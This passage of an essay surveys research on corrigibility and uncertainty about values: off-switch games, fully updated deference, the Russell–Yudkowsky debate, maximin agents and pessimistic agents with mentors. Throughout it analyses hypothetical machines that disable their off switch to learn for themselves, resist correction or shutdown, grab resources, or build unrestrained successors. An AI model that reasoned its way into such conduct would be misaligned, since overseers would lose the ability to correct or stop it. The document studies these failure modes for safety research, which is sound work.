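They also simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, although it had as much reason for doubt as the others. Robots that kept even a rough set of probabilities sometimes deferred. To defer, an agent therefore has to represent its uncertainty and use it when it decides, which a system trained to output only a best guess doesn't do.

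Asking may also take time or effort. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that minor changes to the original assumptions can stop a machine from deferring. It examines the assumptions that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that her feedback takes no time or effort. In the example with normal beliefs and a perfect judge, a 0.01 reduction in payoff for asking is enough to make the confident robot act alone, while the uncertain robot would accept a reduction of up to 0.40. A robot like this asks only about the decisions it finds doubtful, which might still prevent some of the worst outcomes if those decisions include the ones that could cause them.

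### When people and machines know different things

Human error isn't the only reason for a machine to act alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a human who judges perfectly but lacks some of the machine's information. She wants to delete some files, and her computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system. The machine has some code that is equally likely to suit only the old system or only the new one. She knows which system she has, and the machine knows which code it has. Running the code has these values:

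| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she can judge only by her own system. She refuses if she has the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agrees if she has the new one, where it averages 2. Overall, this is worth 1. The pair do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows the code is new whenever the machine asks, so she refuses if she has the old system and agrees if she has the new one. This is worth 7/4, the most any arrangement can achieve.

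Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information, giving the machine less, or letting them exchange a few messages can make the machine defer less often. A very capable machine would probably know a great deal that people don't, and it couldn't always tell them all of it before they had to decide.

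### Learning first and then acting alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the robot in the off-switch game can learn about U only by letting the human decide. With other sources of information, a robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how accurate the agent's uncertainty is and on where else it can get information.

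Suppose the robot can disable the switch and discover U exactly, but doing so reduces its payoff by c. It will then act if U is positive and stop if it is negative, so this option is worth E[max(U, 0)] − c. A perfect human judge would make the same decision without that loss, so the robot still prefers to wait for her. If she makes mistakes, the robot prefers to learn U for itself whenever those mistakes would reduce its expected payoff by more than c. For the uncertain robot, waiting is worth 1.32 if the human's errors have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.40 for a perfect decision. The robot will therefore defer to her only if learning U would reduce its payoff by more than about 0.08.

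A machine may also bypass people because they are less able than it is to act on what they know. Suppose the agent with 100 units of metal is 60 percent confident that paperclips are the right good to make and 40 percent confident that staples are. People know which good they want, and would make 70 of it if the agent let them switch it off and take the metal. The agent would prefer that to making paperclips at once, which has an expected value of 60. But if it can spend 10 units of metal on finding out what people want, it can then make 90 of the right good. In that case, it would let people take over only if they could make at least 90.

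This is the problem of fully updated deference. It can arise before the agent has learned anything, because an agent that foresees it will later know enough to do without people already has a reason to stop them from switching it off.

Designers can't avoid the problem by making the agent believe that watching people teaches it nothing about what they want, because that belief would also remove its reason to defer. The agent defers only because it expects people's decisions to reflect the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn from them.

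Doubt that no evidence could resolve doesn't make an agent defer to people either, because it averages out into one fixed utility function, as in Yudkowsky's example of the destroyed coin. If people think this function is wrong and try to change it, the agent has the same reason to resist them as a paperclip maximiser would.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander's 2022 article *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* includes a short exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky about this problem, which Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised. Alexander illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, pointing out that it will never be sure of the colour if it goes ahead without them. The machine asks them what their favourite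 colour is, and when they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

Russell objected that this machine is absolutely certain that people want paperclips, which is false. It could be that certain only if its prior (its probabilities before seeing any evidence) gave every other goal zero probability. A machine with a more open prior would gradually move towards the truth, and in the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

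Russell also argued that the off-switch game already covers the option of learning first, because "keep observing" is one more act the robot can announce. If observing might do harm, for example because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot can't be certain that people will allow it, so it should let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object. This reply works if people judge perfectly, but if they don't, the robot may treat their refusal to let it keep observing as another mistake.

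Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. He argued that the machine can predict this point, and will protect itself until then and afterwards maximise the average of the remaining possible utility functions. He believes that any learning rule people now know how to state would produce an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

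They also disagreed about how much designers gain by having a machine learn human values. Alexander had written that this moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to get the learning rule right the first time. Russell compared this objection to complaining about someone who was asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number and instead wrote a program to calculate it and proved the program correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning people's values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. A perfect rule would give people a machine they could safely leave in charge, but if the rule had a mistake, the machine would not let them fix it.

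Another dispute was about whether anyone knows how to give an AI system this kind of uncertainty. Alexander had said that nobody does. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning systems, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. Yudkowsky accepted that people can train some systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, but not to pursue actual paperclips in the outside world.

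Alexander didn't feel able to say who was right. He thought it depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. Russell's argument makes sense if that can't happen, and Yudkowsky's makes sense if it can.

### Whether a wrong model corrects itself

Suppose a machine is considering an act that is worth 1 if it has understood people correctly and −100 if it has not. It believes that people object to 10 percent of good acts and 90 percent of bad ones, so each independent objection multiplies the odds that the act is bad by nine. If the machine initially assigns a probability of one in a million to the act being bad, it will go ahead after four objections but not after five. If it starts with a probability of zero, no number of objections will stop it, because it will attribute them all to human error.

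Russell's condition, that the prior shouldn't exclude the truth, is therefore essential. But it may not be enough if people have time for only one objection, or if the machine assumes that all their objections come from the same misunderstanding.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey's response to the off-switch game, argues that this kind of mistake is realistic. If programmers give a machine an incorrect prior or an incorrect model of human rewards, its beliefs don't approach the truth, and people can be worse off when it departs from their instructions. Carey considers having the machine check how well its model has predicted people's actions. This would catch some of these errors, but a separate mistake in its model of the world could still let it ignore shutdown orders. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's work, says it is important to consider systems that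 obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, obedience might depend only on one small module that programmers have verified, rather than an entire prior.

Ivan Vendrov has defended the uncertainty approach by arguing that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. Suppose the true human utility function is among the machine's candidates, and the machine refuses to let people switch it off because it expects to serve that function better by staying on. If it is right, switching it off would be a mistake by people's own standards. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and more capable machines should have fewer of those. Vendrov argues that the fault in MIRI's example is its prior, which excludes the true utility function.

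Vendrov admits that this fault may be hard to avoid. A prior that includes every computable utility function is easy to describe, but a machine that reasons with it might be impossible to build in practice. Developers may also prefer machines that get things done to machines with accurate beliefs. One critic added that the rule for learning values partly determines what the machine counts as a mistake, so greater capability won't correct a wrong rule.

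The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Vendrov that people had hoped that if a machine let them correct it, they wouldn't need a learning rule that gives the right answer after unlimited evidence. The argument about fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about values doesn't remove the need for such a rule. A machine that defers only because it is uncertain will defer reliably only if its learning rule is sound, which is when people have the least need to correct it.

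Christiano still thought the approach might be useful if machines are a long way from learning everything they can, or as a temporary measure. He understood Russell to believe that cognitive science may be able to keep up with AI, so that people always have a good enough prior for the machines of the day. But he doubted that uncertainty addresses the worst dangers. People obviously don't want a machine to kill everyone, so a machine that did so would probably not be acting out of realistic uncertainty about what they want. Vendrov agreed with most of this and thought they perhaps disagreed only about how best to explain the problem.

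Vendrov's defence also assumes that there is a true human utility function for the prior to include. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being uncertain which utility function people have is different from being uncertain whether they have one. Some philosophers, including Isaiah Berlin, have held that certain human values can't be measured against each other. If they are right, even the broadest prior over utility functions excludes the truth. A machine could still learn a function that served people well, but it couldn't rely on further evidence to remove the remaining error.

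### Recent work on assistance games

For years, the most obvious practical objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve large ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first method to work at scale. Its developers used it to build a Minecraft assistant that can help a player who may have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This weakens Alexander's complaint that nobody knows how to apply the idea with modern methods, though Minecraft is an artificial environment of the kind that Yudkowsky had set aside.

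In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must learn to understand each other. They provide the first efficient methods with a guaranteed result. In the long run, these methods achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is false.

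Their guarantee allows the human's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so it doesn't cover an assistant that shapes what people want. The assistant also sees the payoff after each round. This helps it learn, but in the off-switch game such independent information could make deference unnecessary.

An uncertain machine can also be impossible to correct because people have no way of telling it that it is wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants shape A, but the robot thinks there is a 75 percent chance that she wants shape B. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape B.

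She places a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone, it expects her to do this with certainty if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. The probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. The robot still thinks that B is more likely and completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would have made it certain that she wanted B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in B, nothing she can do will make it build A.

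The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown this by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, a robot that reasons this way learns the person's goal in one step. Critics worry that people may not be signalling as the robot assumes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even so, the assumption gives people more control because it makes the robot more responsive to what they do.

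Deference becomes harder to secure when there are several machines. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines that would each defer when alone will still defer as a group. Suppose two rival countries each have a machine that would normally wait for human approval. If each machine expects the other to act without waiting, both may act at once, because waiting could give the other country an advantage. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, calculate when two machines serving the same human will both ask for supervision. In some of their cases, a machine becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational, the opposite of what happens in the original off-switch game.

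*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether a machine that cared about human preferences would override people so readily. Such a machine would prefer obeying an order to disobeying it, even if everything else turned out the same, because disobeying fails to respect what people want. In the example with the metal, suppose people minded being overruled as much as losing 25 units of the good they wanted. The agent that learned first and acted alone would then achieve the equivalent of 65 units, so it would prefer to let people take over and make 70. But if people could make only 60, it would still overrule them.

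Other researchers want obedience to outweigh any such gain. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a machine with five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first and success at the task comes last, so no amount of success can compensate for a failure to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, likewise give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, but they keep uncertainty and incomplete preferences for learning what people want. In either design, the machine's reason to obey a shutdown instruction comes from the order of its priorities, so that reason would remain even after it had learned all it could about human values.

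## Uncertainty about values that cannot be given probabilities

Premise 3 of the argument for restraint is that no single set of probabilities over utility functions is justified, so a powerful agent can't use one to average those functions and maximise the result. Nobody has a record of how often claims like "beauty matters as much as happiness" have turned out to be true. The agent could pick probabilities anyway, but others would be just as defensible and might lead it to act very differently.

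The agent need not be completely ignorant. Suppose the agent with 100 units of metal thinks the probability that only paperclips matter is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and has no reason to favour any figure in that range. If paperclips don't matter, only staples do, and utility is linear in the amount. Each probability p gives its own average,

V = p × paperclips + (1 − p) × staples,

so a set of probabilities is also a set of utility functions. When members of the set disagree, the agent needs some further rule.

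### Three rules for choosing

Under maximin, the agent chooses the plan whose lowest value across the range of p is highest.

A plan's regret at a given p is the value of the best plan for that p minus the plan's own value. An agent using minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest regret across the possible values of p is smallest.

Under the unanimity rule, the agent prefers x to y only if every utility function in the set ranks x above y. It may choose any plan that no other plan beats unanimously.

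The worst case and the largest regret always occur at one end of the range, so two columns of values are enough to apply all three rules:

| Paperclips / staples | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.7 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 70 / 30 | 42 | 58 | 42 | 28 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 0 / 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 / 40, with 20 units unused | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

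An agent that uses either maximin or minimax regret chooses the even split. An agent that averaged with a single probability of 0.6 would have made only paperclips, so in this case lacking probabilities leads the agent to hedge.

The unanimity rule does not rank plans that use all the metal against each other. Of any two such plans, the one with more paperclips is better at p = 0.7 and worse at p = 0.3. The agent may therefore choose 50/50, but it may also choose 100/0, as a single-minded paperclip maximiser would. The rule excludes only plans that waste metal, such as making 40 of each when 50 of each is possible.

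Benavoli and colleagues consider both this rule and a second, which permits any option that is best according to at least one utility function in the set. If the set contained only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the second rule would permit all paperclips or all staples but forbid the even split, because it is not best according to either function. Neither rule requires the compromise that premise 4 seems to call for.

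### Why the maximin agent still wants more metal

Uncertainty about its values changes how the agent uses power, but doesn't stop it from wanting power. With 100 units of metal, the maximin agent can guarantee itself a value of 50. With 200 it can guarantee 100, so it would take another 100 units from whoever was using them. The other two rules also lead the agent to take the metal, because every utility function in the set assigns a higher value to having more. An even split of 200 units is worth 100 at every p, while no plan for 100 units is worth more than 70.

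A little algebra shows why. If all the facts are known, the worst-case value of any outcome is

0.7 × (the scarcer good) + 0.3 × (the more plentiful good).

The maximin rule scores each outcome by the lowest utility that any of the agent's candidate utility functions gives it. These scores are themselves a utility function. So although the agent has no probabilities with which to average the candidates, the rule still combines them into one fixed goal, which the agent maximises. An agent that was certain it valued this balance between the candidates would behave in the same way.

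The agent will leave other people's metal alone only if the set includes a utility function that counts taking it as bad. Suppose the agent suspects that taking the second hundred would be a serious wrong, worth −500, and that nothing it made would matter by comparison. It puts the probability of this view anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. In the worst case, 10 percent, taking the metal and splitting it evenly is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, while leaving it is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, so a maximin agent leaves it. An agent that used the midpoint of 5 percent would take the metal, because taking it would be worth 70 and leaving it 47.5. Maximin can therefore make an agent more cautious than averaging does, but only about harms that someone has thought to include in the set.

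### The worst case and the limits of the set

Critics of maximin object that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose a new process could turn the 100 units into 119 paperclips and 19 staples, which would be worth 49 at p = 0.3 and 89 at p = 0.7. The maximin agent would still choose the even split, which is always worth 50, giving up a possible gain of 39 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

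An agent using minimax regret chooses the new process, whose largest regret is 21. But regret depends on what other options are available, which can make the rule inconsistent. Before the process existed, the agent preferred a 50/50 split, with a largest regret of 20, to a 74/26 split, with a largest regret of about 30. Once the process exists, the largest regret of the 50/50 split rises to 39 while that of the 74/26 split is still about 30, so the agent prefers the 74/26 split, although neither split has changed.

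A further difficulty is where the set comes from. An agent that could not justify a probability of 0.6 now has to justify two figures, 0.3 and 0.7, and its behaviour can depend heavily on them:

| Range for p | Maximin | Minimax regret | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | any full split |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 | any full split |
| 0.49 to 0.7 | 50 / 50 | 95 / 5 | any full split |
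| 0.51 to 0.7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Raising the lower limit from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the maximin agent switch from an even split to paperclips alone. A defender can reply that a wide range is easier to justify than a narrow one. But the widest range makes evidence useless, because if the agent starts with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, evidence changes each probability but together they still fill the whole range.

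A moderate range has the opposite weakness, because evidence can quickly make every probability in it favour the same action. If an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time recommends paperclips, the range of 0.3 to 0.7 becomes about 0.63 to 0.90. The agent still has no single probability, but under all three rules it now makes only paperclips. With a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99, this would take four such recommendations. The lack of a single probability restrains the agent in this example only while the probabilities in its range favour different actions.

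### Exploitation and the Bayesian reply

Decision theorists often test a rule by asking whether a trader could use it to make the agent lose something for nothing. An agent that follows the unanimity rule looks vulnerable. Suppose it holds 70 paperclips and 30 staples. It may swap them for 30 paperclips and 70 staples, since neither bundle is better at every p. For the same reason, it may then swap those for 69 paperclips and 29 staples, which leaves it with one fewer of each than it started with.

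The agent can protect itself by never accepting anything unanimously worse than something it has already given up, so it would refuse the second swap. This policy requires memory. It also makes choices depend on history, which may seem odd but isn't a loss. An agent that had started with the 30 paperclips and 70 staples, for example, would still be free to accept the 69 paperclips and 29 staples.

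Maximin exposes an agent to a different kind of loss, in which it refuses two trades that together would have left it better off whatever p is. One paperclip and one staple together are worth 1 for any value of p. Suppose an agent holds 80 such pairs, and a trader offers it 100 paperclips for 40 of them. The pairs are worth 40 and the paperclips could be worth as little as 30, so the agent refuses. A second trader offers 100 staples for the other 40 pairs, and the agent refuses for the same reason. Accepting both offers would have left it with 100 pairs. An agent with any single probability would have accepted at least one of them, because the paperclips are worth more than 40 if p is above 0.4, and the staples are worth more than 40 if p is below 0.6.

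A maximin agent that knows both traders are coming will compare whole plans and accept both offers. Foresight therefore removes much of the problem, and a powerful agent may have a lot of foresight. But it can't help when the agent doesn't expect the second trader.

Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent always has a single set of probabilities, reply more generally that any choice reveals a probability, whatever the agent claims. This is nearly right for one decision taken alone. An agent with p = 0.5 would be content with the even split, so the maximin agent's choice is consistent with that probability. But if each staple took two units of metal, the maximin agent would make about 33 of each good, and only an agent with p = 1/3 would be content with that. The extra metal needed is no evidence that staples matter more. The trades the maximin agent will accept don't fit a single probability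 either. It will give up at most 30 pairs for 100 paperclips and at most 30 for 100 staples, while for an agent with one probability these two limits would add up to 100.

The Bayesian reply therefore does not describe how such an agent behaves, but it is stronger as a criticism, because the agent that refused both traders did worse than it would have done if it had assigned any probability.

### Eckersley's theorems

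An agent may also have incomplete preferences because the principles it wants to respect conflict. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain plausible conditions. One of these proofs has four steps and begins with population A, a thousand people who all have a very high welfare of 100.

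1. Raise those people to 101 and add a million people with lives barely worth living, at 1. Adding worthwhile lives while making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse, so the result, B, is at least as good as A.
2. Replace B with an equally large population, C, in which everyone has 2. If the added group is large enough, perfect equality at this level is at least as good as the inequality in B.
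3. Raise everyone to 3. This population, D, is better than C, because it is equal and everyone in it has more.
4. A is at least as good as D, because a population with very high welfare can be at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

Together, these steps imply that A is better than itself. A utility function over populations ranks every pair, so it must violate at least one of the four conditions. Averaging several utility functions doesn't avoid this, because the average also ranks every pair.

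According to Eckersley's first uncertainty theorem, an agent that escapes the contradiction by leaving some pairs unranked must do so for at least two of the four comparisons in the cycle. If it accepted three, they would form a chain that determined the fourth, and the contradiction would return.

The second theorem concerns an agent that gives probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the chances of violating each condition must add up to at least 1. For a cycle of n steps, at least one condition must therefore have a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. With four steps, the agent must think at least one condition has a 25 percent or greater chance of being wrong.

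The conflict itself prevents only the first of these agents from having a complete ranking. If the second agent's rankings came with utilities on a common scale, it could average those utilities into a single function, but that function would again violate a condition.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that help allocate medical care, should not use objectives that rank every outcome. A philosopher could instead give up one of the conditions. Some reject step 4 and accept that enough lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a system while there is so little agreement about it. This disagreement gives designers a reason to hold back, but it doesn't show that the correct ranking is incomplete.

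An agent that can't rank its options may be unable to act. Eckersley lists several ways out, none of them ideal:

- do nothing
- ask for human supervision
- choose at random
- search for a clearly better option
- treat the options as equally good
- do research to break the tie

An agent that does nothing whenever it is undecided can end up with a worse result than any of the options it was considering. In the example with the metal, doing nothing is worth zero and every full split is worth at least 30 under every member of the agent's set. Choosing at random avoids systematically favouring one objective, but over a long series the choices could undermine each other, as when the donor pays for both fertility treatment and contraception. Eckersley suggests that an agent with probabilities for which option is better could take the one most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise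 ask.

Eckersley also offers two conjectures without proof. The first is that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. The maximin agent is a problem for the second conjecture. The exception covers people who want the metal for themselves, because they threaten both paperclips and staples. Because resources are useful for almost any objective, the exception could cover most people most of the time.

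### Values with no exact size

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr gives a different reason for using sets of functions. Some moral theories seem to rank options without implying how much better one is than another. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two theories is right. The first assigns −83 to act 1 and 23 to act 2, while the second only ranks act 1 above act 2. The agent can't average the two theories' values, because the second supplies no numbers.

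Carr proposes representing such a theory by a set of functions. There is no true number, so the set doesn't represent ignorance of one. Carr compares this to asking for the latitude of Chile, where the most accurate answer is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, and more evidence would not narrow it to a point.

For a theory that only ranks options, the set contains every function with the right order, however large or small the gaps. The functions have no upper or lower limit, so an agent can't use maximin. Carr finds that the rules that still work would generally be extraordinarily permissive. In the two-act example, if the agent is 99 percent confident in the first theory, that theory gives act 2 an expected lead of 0.99 × 106, or about 105 units. But the set for the second theory includes functions that favour act 1 by more than 10,500 units, enough to reverse the ranking even at 1 percent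 credence. Under the unanimity rule, any credence in the second theory, however small, therefore stops the agent from preferring act 2. This differs from the earlier problem, in which a theory with enormous stakes could determine the agent's decisions.

Carr doubts that many theories only rank options. Suppose the options are giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. A theory that only ranked them could not imply that the third is much worse than the second while the second is only slightly worse than the first, and Carr thinks it might never be rational to take such a theory seriously. More plausibly, a theory implies the rough sizes of some differences between options and leaves others open. The sets would then be narrower, and an agent could rule out more options.

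### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that an AI system must allow for incomplete preferences because people have them. Their machine has ordinary probabilities, but these concern which set of utility functions a person has. Suppose it has learned that she uses two, with the following values:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.25 | 1.79 |
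| B | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| C | 9.10 | 8.88 |

She prefers B to A, because B is better by both functions, but she can't rank B against C. However much the machine learns about her, it will not find one function to maximise. Premise 3 may therefore be stronger than necessary for the argument for restraint. An agent could assign a probability to everything it is uncertain about and still lack a single goal, if the values it is trying to serve don't form one.

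Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues show how this can mislead a machine. A person who has to choose between B and C may weigh her two utilities differently from one day to the next, and so choose differently. The machine will treat this inconsistency as error. If it is also certain of what it has learned, it will never defer to her. Letting her say that B and C are incomparable removes this problem, but it leaves the machine undecided whenever no action is clearly better.

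Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority requires non-Archimedean preferences, in which some goods outweigh any amount of others. If preferences are Archimedean, enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one.

Suppose a machine gets a bonus of 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down or stay on, and each task it could finish by ignoring a shutdown order is worth 30. With three tasks left, it gains 100 by obeying and 90 by disobeying, so it obeys. With four tasks left, it gains 120 by disobeying, so it disobeys. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make it disobey. An infinite bonus gives every obedient act infinite utility, so the machine has no reason to prefer good work to bad.

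Benavoli and colleagues instead give each act two scores, one for following the instruction and one for the task. The machine ranks acts by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. It therefore obeys no matter how many tasks remain, and it still chooses the better of two obedient acts. Since the first score depends on what the person has asked for, the machine has no reason to cause a shutdown nobody wants. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a machine might not learn this pattern from examples. If its data left out whether the person had asked for a shutdown, it would learn to favour whichever act was more common in the data.

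Absolute priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown an easier case, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. In their model, the machine directly decides whether to obey. A machine that was less sure of its own future behaviour might give up any amount of useful work to improve its chance of obeying by one in a billion. The model also leaves out time, and they acknowledge that a machine might accept a loss now to influence the shutdown button later.

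### Agents that assume the worst about anything new

An agent can apply maximin to its beliefs about the world instead of a list of values. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from rewards and starts with a very large collection of models of how the world works. Each model also predicts which actions will bring rewards, so an agent that is unsure which model is right is also unsure what its objective will favour in unfamiliar situations.

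The agent updates a probability for each model as it gains experience. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a level β, such as 0.95. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. This partly answers the complaint that the choice of set is arbitrary, since the agent's own probabilities determine the set once the designer has chosen β. The agent also leaves out the least probable models, so it doesn't plan for every conceivable disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

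A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It calculates how well the modelled mentor would do in the modelled world, and lets the real mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor act whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

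Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause E. The agent doesn't need to be told what E is, because for every accurate model of the world, its collection contains a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. Both models fit past experience equally well, since E hasn't happened.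 If the second model is in the set, the worst case of causing E is a reward of zero forever, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, the agent needs β = 0.999999 for a guarantee of 99 percent. At β = 0.99, the formula guarantees nothing. The twin for an event that takes a long description will usually have a very small c. The agent can therefore still act, even though everything it does is unprecedented under some sufficiently detailed description.

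Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to this agent as a means to reward. Taking control of all the world's metal would be such an event if nobody had done it before. Unlike the maximin agent with the metal, this agent is limited by doubt in its pursuit of power, because the set always includes a model in which taking control of the metal ends badly.

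The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would also avoid being the first to cure a disease. It does not protect against anything the mentor has already done. The method also takes far too much computation for realistic problems, and Cohen and Hutter present it as a model for practical approximations.

### The same caution from a single set of probabilities

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar caution without maximin. Their agent has one set of probabilities and maximises expected reward. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, for some large number L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards from familiar behaviour, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

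A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent believes there is a probability q that every future reward will be −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,000, a q of about 0.2 percent is enough to bring in the mentor. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn from what mentors do.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does. The minimum L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. Their guarantee weakens more gradually than Cohen and Hutter's, which ends after the event first occurs. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the agent won't cause the event until it has happened at least 36 times.

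They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that the share of time that mentors are in control falls towards zero. This share can fall slowly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so the agent values each step's reward 1 percent less than the one before. With their settings, random handovers alone would then leave mentors in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step and about 4 percent around the trillionth.

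No computer can run the agent exactly, and its caution may rule out anything its mentors cannot do themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Their result weakens the case that an agent must lack probabilities to be restrained. They describe the agent's ignorance of unfamiliar situations as Knightian uncertainty, but they represent it within a single set of probabilities. The agent is cautious because of how much it thinks it could lose, an amount the designers choose. With L = 1, the same agent would hand over for safety only if it were certain of the worst outcome.

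## The objection that doubt about values is itself a human preference

How cautious Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is depends on a number that its designers choose. According to the objection to premise 4, all restraint under doubt also depends on something besides the doubt. An agent that doubts its values will hold back only if it also prefers to hold back when in doubt, and a mind need not have that preference.

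### From doubt to action

The agent with 100 units of metal puts the probability that only paperclips matter between 0.3 and 0.7. Under maximin, it splits the metal evenly. A more hopeful agent could choose a plan with the highest best-case value, making only paperclips or only staples, since either plan could be worth 70. The two agents agree about every fact and share the same uncertainty, so no observation would show that one of them had made a mistake.

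David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to ones about what ought to be. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives the example that "It is sunny outside" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless the speaker also thinks something like "it is better to be warm than cold". Similarly, "I can't say how likely it is that my goal is wrong" doesn't imply "I ought not to push it to the limit" unless the speaker also has some preference about how to act in ignorance.

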